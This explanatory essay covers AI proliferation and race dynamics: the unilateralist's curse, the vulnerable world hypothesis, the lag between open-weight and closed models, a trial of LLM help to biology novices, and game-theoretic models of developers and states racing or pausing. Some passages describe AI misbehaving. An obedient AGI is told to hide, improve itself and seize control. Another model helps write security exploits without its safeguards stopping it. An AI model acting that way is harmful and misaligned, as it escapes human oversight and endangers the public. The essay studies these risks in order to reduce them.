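If AI halves the typical error, an actor has to be wrong by two standard deviations before it acts, and the risk from five actors drops to 11 per cent. But if the same AI also lets fifty actors do what only five could do before, the risk rises to 68 per cent, which is higher than at the start. Just 38 actors are enough to cancel the benefit of better judgement.

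| Standard deviation of the error | Risk with 5 actors | Risk with 50 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the error is halved again, and the risk stays very small even with fifty actors, because a normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations only about once in 30,000 times. Good enough judgement can therefore offset wider access, at least for acts that are clearly bad. For an act with a true value of −0.25, the risk from five actors in the last row is again 58 per cent, though the loss is smaller.

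Shared advice also changes the result. If all five actors rely on one AI model and fully adopt its error, they behave like a single actor, and the risk with the halved error is 2.3 per cent. But none of them can then notice when the model is wrong.

The curse also works in reverse, when something needs everyone's agreement and any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If a treaty with a true value of +1 needs five signatures, and each party's estimate of that value has a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one refuses. Well-meaning developers who can each act alone could therefore be too quick to release a dangerous model, and the same developers could be too slow to agree on a good limit.

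#### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each actor becomes less willing to act or veto alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The actors could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. That isn't always practical, because they may not know who the others are, and sharing the details may itself be the dangerous act. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

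An actor that can't consult the others can still correct for the curse. Its decision to act matters only if everyone else holds back, so it should estimate the act's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic member of the group. In practice, this means acting only if its initial estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible acts and the errors in actors' estimates both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

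If four actors each act only when their estimate is above 1, an act worth −1 goes ahead 9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they acted on any positive estimate. The higher bar also makes the group miss some good opportunities. An act worth +1 goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, whereas it would be almost certain to go ahead if they acted on any positive estimate.

The actors can also keep their opinions and leave the decision to a rule, an approach that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest of five people decide alone, cuts the risk in the original example from 58 to 16 per cent. A majority vote cuts it to 3 per cent, because three people would have to make the same mistake. If no vote is possible, each actor can guess how a vote would have gone and act on that.

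In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. AI developers would find the same approach harder if even one of them refused to follow the group's decision. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate, one of which wants a vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. Obeying national law doesn't solve that problem, because the nation that most favours the project is the most likely to permit it.

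Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the awkward objection that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials able to leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial.

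Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought the amount of such action closer to what was best. The objection is strong where others can undo a mistake, since a society can then tolerate many bad initiatives for the sake of a few very good ones. It is much weaker for a released pathogen or published model weights.

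### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Better judgement and votes help only with actors who mean well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology gave everyone the means of mass destruction, including those who don't. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

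Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Physicists might try to keep the method secret, but others would rediscover it, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. He thinks it was luck that real nuclear bombs instead require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

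Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

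Whether a technology is a black ball depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year of work, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If ten million people each had the means to destroy civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of using them, the formula gives a risk above 99.99 per cent. Halving each person's chance still leaves the risk above 99 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would typically reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how many willing users it would take for a new technology to devastate the world, and halving their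 number matters only if the number required falls in a narrow range.

Some black balls could cause a catastrophe even if no one had unusual motives. Bostrom also describes weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and profitable activities whose small harms add up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. In other cases, even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with a technology because they missed its hidden danger.

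As a partial remedy, Bostrom recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first. For general protection, he thinks the world would need stronger global governance and policing that could intercept almost any attempt at mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, such a system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

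Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and deliberately says very little about the dangers of such surveillance. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis still shows why a low average willingness to do harm offers little protection once enough people have the means.

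### Obedient AI in many hands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, might be a black ball even if it always did what its owner asked. One argument starts with the claim that obedient AI will probably be easier to build than AI that acts for humanity as a whole. The people running AGI projects may also prefer AI that obeys them.

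The first developer to build AGI could try to prevent everyone else from building it. But if progress is gradual, the developer would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, so the developer may well decide not to try. In that case, AGI spreads until somebody tells a system to hide, improve itself and take control before anyone else does.

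If the first actor to attack wins permanently, the actors face a many-player prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, so the threat of later punishment cannot restrain them.

That description fits a holder who would rather rule than live in peace. One who prefers peace is in something closer to a stag hunt and attacks only out of fear. Extra players make trust harder, as they did for the developers considering a slowdown. If a holder thinks each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with three holders in all and 62 per cent with twenty. A holder who strikes first whenever an attack seems more likely than not would therefore wait in the group of three but strike in the group of twenty.

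#### Replies to the argument

There may be a contradiction in the argument. If a first attack can win permanently, the leading developer could have used its lead to stop the others. If the leader couldn't stop them, perhaps a later attacker couldn't either. One possible answer is that an attack can be feasible but so dangerous that a cautious leader puts it off, leaving it to someone less scrupulous. That would remove the contradiction, but the outcome would then depend on who holds AGI and how far ahead they are, not just on the spread of AGI.

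Powerful AI helps defenders as well as attackers. It can help people prove that software is free of certain flaws and prepare for disease outbreaks, and an attacker would face many defenders with AI systems of their own. How much this helps probably depends on the field. Causing an explosion is often easier than preventing one, and biology may favour attackers more than software does. Bostrom also acknowledges that some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop.

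A very capable AI might also warn its owner that an attack would end in disaster, and find a deal that leaves every holder better off. This would help with owners who attack out of fear or error, but an owner who wants a disaster would ignore the advice.

A situation with only a few holders may be stable. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Some people argue that more holders can strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would have to fear all the others. That would work only if the others knew who attacked and could strike back. According to Bostrom, many nuclear strategists credit the stability of the later Cold War to forces that could survive a surprise attack, such as missile submarines.

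Scholars disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding nuclear war. If nine states each had a 1 per cent chance of starting one in any year, the risk over twenty years would be 84 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore suggests that each state's yearly chance was well below 1 per cent, unless they were very lucky. This is some reason for hope if only a few governments control AGI, but less if thousands of private owners do.

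Deterrence also becomes less reliable as more actors hold powerful AI tools. Threats of punishment, or of sabotage against a rival's AI project, may restrain governments and companies that have a lot to lose. They won't restrain the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction whatever happened to them, even if the authorities catch every attacker.

Governments could therefore try to limit how many actors hold these tools. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so that laboratories needn't own the machines that make it. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control because the material is scarce. But a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy, and even if a company protects its own, access remains restricted only until someone else publishes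 an equally capable model.

### How fast capability spreads

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks how long that takes for AI in general using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

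Epoch measured the lag by taking the best open model available each day and finding the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model. Epoch warns that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

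The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate comes from AISI's own tests of models including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Open models therefore seem to be catching up in cyber but not in general.

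A later open model shows why a single figure for the lag can mislead. A joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed significantly below the latest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, and that it helped write programs that exploit security flaws without its safeguards blocking the work.

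Closed models also reach many people, but the companies that run them can refuse a request or close an account. They lose that control once the weights are public, though users can then adapt the model to their own needs, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Publishing the weights raises *N* in the formula, and nobody can lower it again.

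Restricting access to the best models still gives defenders some time to prepare. If AISI's estimate holds, software owners would have about four to seven months between the first closed model that can exploit a flaw and the first open model that can do the same. That may be enough time to patch important software, but probably not to prepare the world for a new disease.

### How much AI help adds

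A person with a powerful model may still be unable to do much harm with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and to large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to have the internet but no LLMs.

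Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff provided safety training but no scientific instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

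Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants either.

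So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results across tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be a small reduction, nothing or a large improvement. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so AI probably helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

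The LLMs gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching. Confidence in AI fell during the trial among participants who had access to it and rose among those who didn't. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

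The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one process. But it tested novices, who may be worse than experts at spotting an AI's mistakes, and gave them only four hours of training in using LLMs. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, particularly as models and users improve.

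A modest increase in each person's chance of success can matter less than an increase in the number of people who try. Suppose a hundred people attempt a catastrophic act, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding. The risk that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, which would raise the risk to 12.4 per cent. A multiplier of 2.35, the top of their range, would raise it to 21 per cent. If AI left each person's chance of success unchanged but encouraged ten times as many people to try, the risk would be 63 per cent. The trial was not designed to measure whether AI encourages more people to try.

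Models with about the same general capability as those in the trial are no longer available only from companies that can restrict their use. GPT-5, which participants could use from August 2025, scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6.

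## Racing and holding back among leading developers and states

The speed of frontier AI development depends on what a few rivals expect of one another. In most models of this contest, rivals race when the danger of a shared catastrophe is small. When the danger is large, they hold back in some models but still race in others.

### A race decided in one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model on which several later ones build. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

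Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster in that case, with µ set to 2, so that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
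|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Cutting corners therefore adds less to a team's expected risk of disaster when there are more teams.

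Knowledge raises the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind must be less cautious to stay ahead. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Teams that know nothing can't react to a close race.

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

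The finding about knowledge also depends on each team moving only once. A team that learns its rival's capability can only pick a safety level, and only once, so it can't slow down, watch whether the rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, a development speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready for, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

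There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. After a pause, existing models stay risky until the threshold reaches their level.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*)

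where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

In the *racing profile*, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. The *pacing profile* has to cover every position the firms might be in:

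- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*.
- If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would cost too much.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may press on for a while before it slows down to let the follower draw level, and if safety is too far behind, it never slows down.

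#### A case in numbers

Suppose the risk is a constant *h* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. An *h* of 0.07 then means roughly a 7 per cent chance of disaster each year. Let *g* be 0.5, α 0.2 and β 0.1. The firms discount future profit at a rate *r* of 0.15 a year. Both start at the threshold, and each earns 1 a year.

If both pace, their profits grow by *g*(α − β), or 0.05 a year, without any danger, which makes them worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10, to each firm. If both race, profits grow by 0.1 a year, but the yearly risk of losing everything, *h*, works like a higher discount rate. Racing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + *h*), which equals 10 when *h* is 0.05. If *h* is higher than that, both firms earn more by pacing.

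But neither firm can choose for both. Suppose *h* is 0.07 and one firm expects its rival to race no matter what. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't reduce the risk, because the rival then sets the frontier. If the firm is ahead, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, but it would give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 0.1 a year, to avoid a risk of 0.07 a year, so it does better by racing. Both racing is therefore still an equilibrium, worth 8.3 to each firm, when each could have had 10.

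Each firm loses less from a joint slowdown than from a solo one. When both slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but is also hurt less by its rival's growth, so the net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.05 a year. The joint loss of 0.05 and the solo loss of 0.1 are the cutoffs that divide the model into three regions.

| Risk *h* | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which profile is an equilibrium |
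|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

When *h* is above 0.1, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so a plan to race no matter what is no longer believable.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects. In one of the paper's examples, with different numbers, a leader on the threshold slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then races on, the leader ends up with 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. This loss is only 1.5 per cent, so in this example a modest assurance might be enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

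"Better" here refers only to the firms' profits. With *h* at 0.04, both firms race and are content to do so, though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 per cent. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore everyone else's losses. If they counted some of those losses, they would start pacing at a lower level of risk.

A slowdown is easier to begin before capability has moved far ahead of safety. With *h* at 0.07, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 1.7 years. If it would take longer, they race, even though they would have been willing to pace had they started on the threshold.

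Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms have less growth to give up. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.1 to 0.04. Greater patience does not change the cutoffs when the risk is constant, but it favours pacing when the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. However, if the risk rises in proportion to that distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

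### What rivals can see

In the worked case, pacing lasts because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for risks up to the higher cutoff, grim trigger sustains pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. This is the earlier repeated-game condition with no delay in detection, so a firm that cheats never receives the temptation payoff.

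AI companies, however, use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead of 1 − *g*, or half a year's progress at full speed. It keeps that lead for good, because its rival has the same top speed. In the worked case, pacing can survive only up to these lags:

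| Risk *h* | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | None |
| 0.052 | 5 months |
| 0.055 | 1 year |
| 0.07 | 4.7 years |
| 0.1 or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The longer lags in the table are probably too long, since the model assumes that both firms know the risk and agree on it. It also assumes that an AI model poses no risk before deployment, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

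Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which assesses frontier models. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals' progress raised the danger. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's newer model can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own, so a firm can benefit from letting rivals see it hold back.

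Transparency has a drawback even there. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they stop. In this model the danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with no one left to race, will have no reason to go on.

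If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. If they learn quickly, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they push the frontier too far first.

In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At moderate trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

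### Two states that could pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states competing for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The formulas follow correctly from the assumptions, but the assumptions need checking.

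Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. What it should do depends on four quantities:

- The *capability gap* is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of lost control*, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
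- *Technological uncertainty* covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, more of it makes the winner harder to predict.

In the model, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins this way has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a risk it avoids if it wins after pausing. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins the contest safely, so "pausing" is an odd name for the choice. The model compares careful development with hasty development, and is less useful for assessing a ban that keeps anyone from building superintelligence.

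Roussel and colleagues find four situations. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, pausing together and racing together are both stable. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1) and shows the values of *C* that produce each situation.

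| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time if both states behave alike, so it has little reason to gamble. The laggard can improve on its 12 per cent chance only by gambling.

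By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the frontrunner is most tempted to race when the two states are level, while the laggard grows more tempted as it falls behind. They describe the temptation as strongest between neck-and-neck rivals, but that is true only of the frontrunner. Preemption extends furthest at a gap of about 0.13, where both states race unless *C* exceeds 3.1, about twice the threshold for level states.

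Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. For evenly matched states, cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold value of *C* for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because a state gains less from sprinting when sprinting is less likely to decide the race.

The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. These numbers don't measure how much riskier racing is than pausing. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, the cost needed for a stable mutual pause between evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

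That is still low for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction. The result depends more heavily on how bad governments think losing control would be, and the paper's evidence on this is indirect: open letters, the creation of AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. These show that concern has grown, but not that any government rates losing control as 1.6 times, or 9 times, as bad as winning would be good.

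### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether racing pays against a rival that holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reduces that question to a short calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if all goes well, but with probability *p* it loses control, which costs *D*. Building alone pays only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *p* passes

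*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at a 10 per cent chance of doom. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The post replies to a writer who thought that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 per cent only for someone who thinks catastrophe is just as bad as winning is good.

The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose the race, but this affects how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is 9 times as bad. When *p* is 12 per cent, just past the crossover, a state should hold back only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will too. When *p* is 20 per cent, it needs to be only 44 per cent sure. Moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt therefore changes little at first.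 The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that any arms control would be extremely unstable, because either side could easily break out and win. That worry applies almost as much to a stag hunt near the crossover.

How leaders value winning is also uncertain. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever. If such a person thinks catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the crossover rises to 33 per cent.

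Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find both games despite the title. In their model, two countries develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if

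(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, accelerating against a cautious rival gains 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If *c* is greater than 2.4, the game becomes a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises that supporters of racing often hold: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival. They argue that, under these premises, a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

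#### When more danger deters nobody

Tan reaches a much darker conclusion about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Kapelko (2026) sets out the mathematics in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. Each rival compares deploying AGI first with deploying it second. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

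Suppose deploying AGI costs the leader 10, is safe with probability 0.8, and leaves the follower a fifth of the value. If a disaster would cost each rival 100, they race once AGI is worth about 21, but the leader expects a loss from deploying it unless it is worth at least 47 or so. If a disaster would cost each of them 1,000, they still race from about 21, but the leader expects a loss until AGI is worth about 328. A worse disaster therefore only widens the range of values at which they race at an expected loss.

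In Tan's model, the follower's restraint prevents nothing because the leader goes ahead, whereas in the LessWrong post, two sides that both hold back avoid the danger altogether. Either could fit, depending on what a state's rival will do. A state has reason to ignore the danger if its rival will certainly build AGI, since it can't reduce the danger by holding back, but not if its restraint would persuade the rival to stop.

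The other models differ in how much one actor's restraint can reduce the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the full cost *c* applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a country that responds by accelerating adds no further danger, and a joint race is always an equilibrium. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's choice creates danger, so a strong frontrunner can make the world safer by pausing alone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the leading firm can reduce the risk by slowing down. In an experimental race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), only the winner can suffer the setback, so the players have no shared danger to prevent.

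Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption, which is one reason they find situations in which restraint is stable.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the danger is compared with the prize, and whether a rival's restraint would reduce that danger. The LessWrong post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the danger at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". These figures don't determine which game the companies are in, because none of the three has said how the loss compares with what his company could win.

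### What two players leave out

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the computing infrastructure and talent for superintelligence are highly concentrated. They expect restraint to be stable in fewer cases with more players.

Suppose a third firm joins the two in the worked case from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, and each firm's progress still raises its own profit at a rate of 0.2 and lowers each rival's at 0.1. When all three race, the harm from two rivals cancels the benefit of each firm's own progress, so nobody's profit grows. All three would then prefer a joint slowdown at any level of risk, rather than only above 0.05 as with two firms. But a leader that expected the others to race would still slow down alone only if the risk were above 0.1, the same threshold as with two firms.

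Fudenberg and Koh note that the main argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. If each firm can see when the others stop, it knows that stopping will lead the rest to stop, one after another. This requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are, which is harder to count on with more rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model many firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, and mechanisms that commit firms to caution can each improve welfare in some cases.

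Two-player models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. The United States contains several leading developers, and its government can't keep the country to a slow pace without restraining all of them. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every four years may put staying in power ahead of the country's long-term interests. The models also end the race once one state has superintelligence, although the other state might still build its own, creating another risk of losing control.

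## How large an agreement can enforce itself

When several actors have to hold back, each can sign an agreement or free ride on those who do. Economists have studied this choice mostly in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) assumes that such a treaty has to be self-enforcing because no third party can enforce it. In both of his models, these treaties do little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

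### Why the coalition stays small

In the simplest version of the argument, contributing costs an actor *c* and gives every actor, including the contributor, *m*. Suppose *m* is less than *c*, so nobody contributes alone, but everyone would gain if all contributed. Each actor first decides whether to sign the agreement. The signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group, while the outsiders contribute nothing.

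In a coalition of *k* signatories, each contribution costs *c* and brings the members *km* between them. They therefore contribute only if *km* is at least *c*, and the stable size is

*k* = the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*m*

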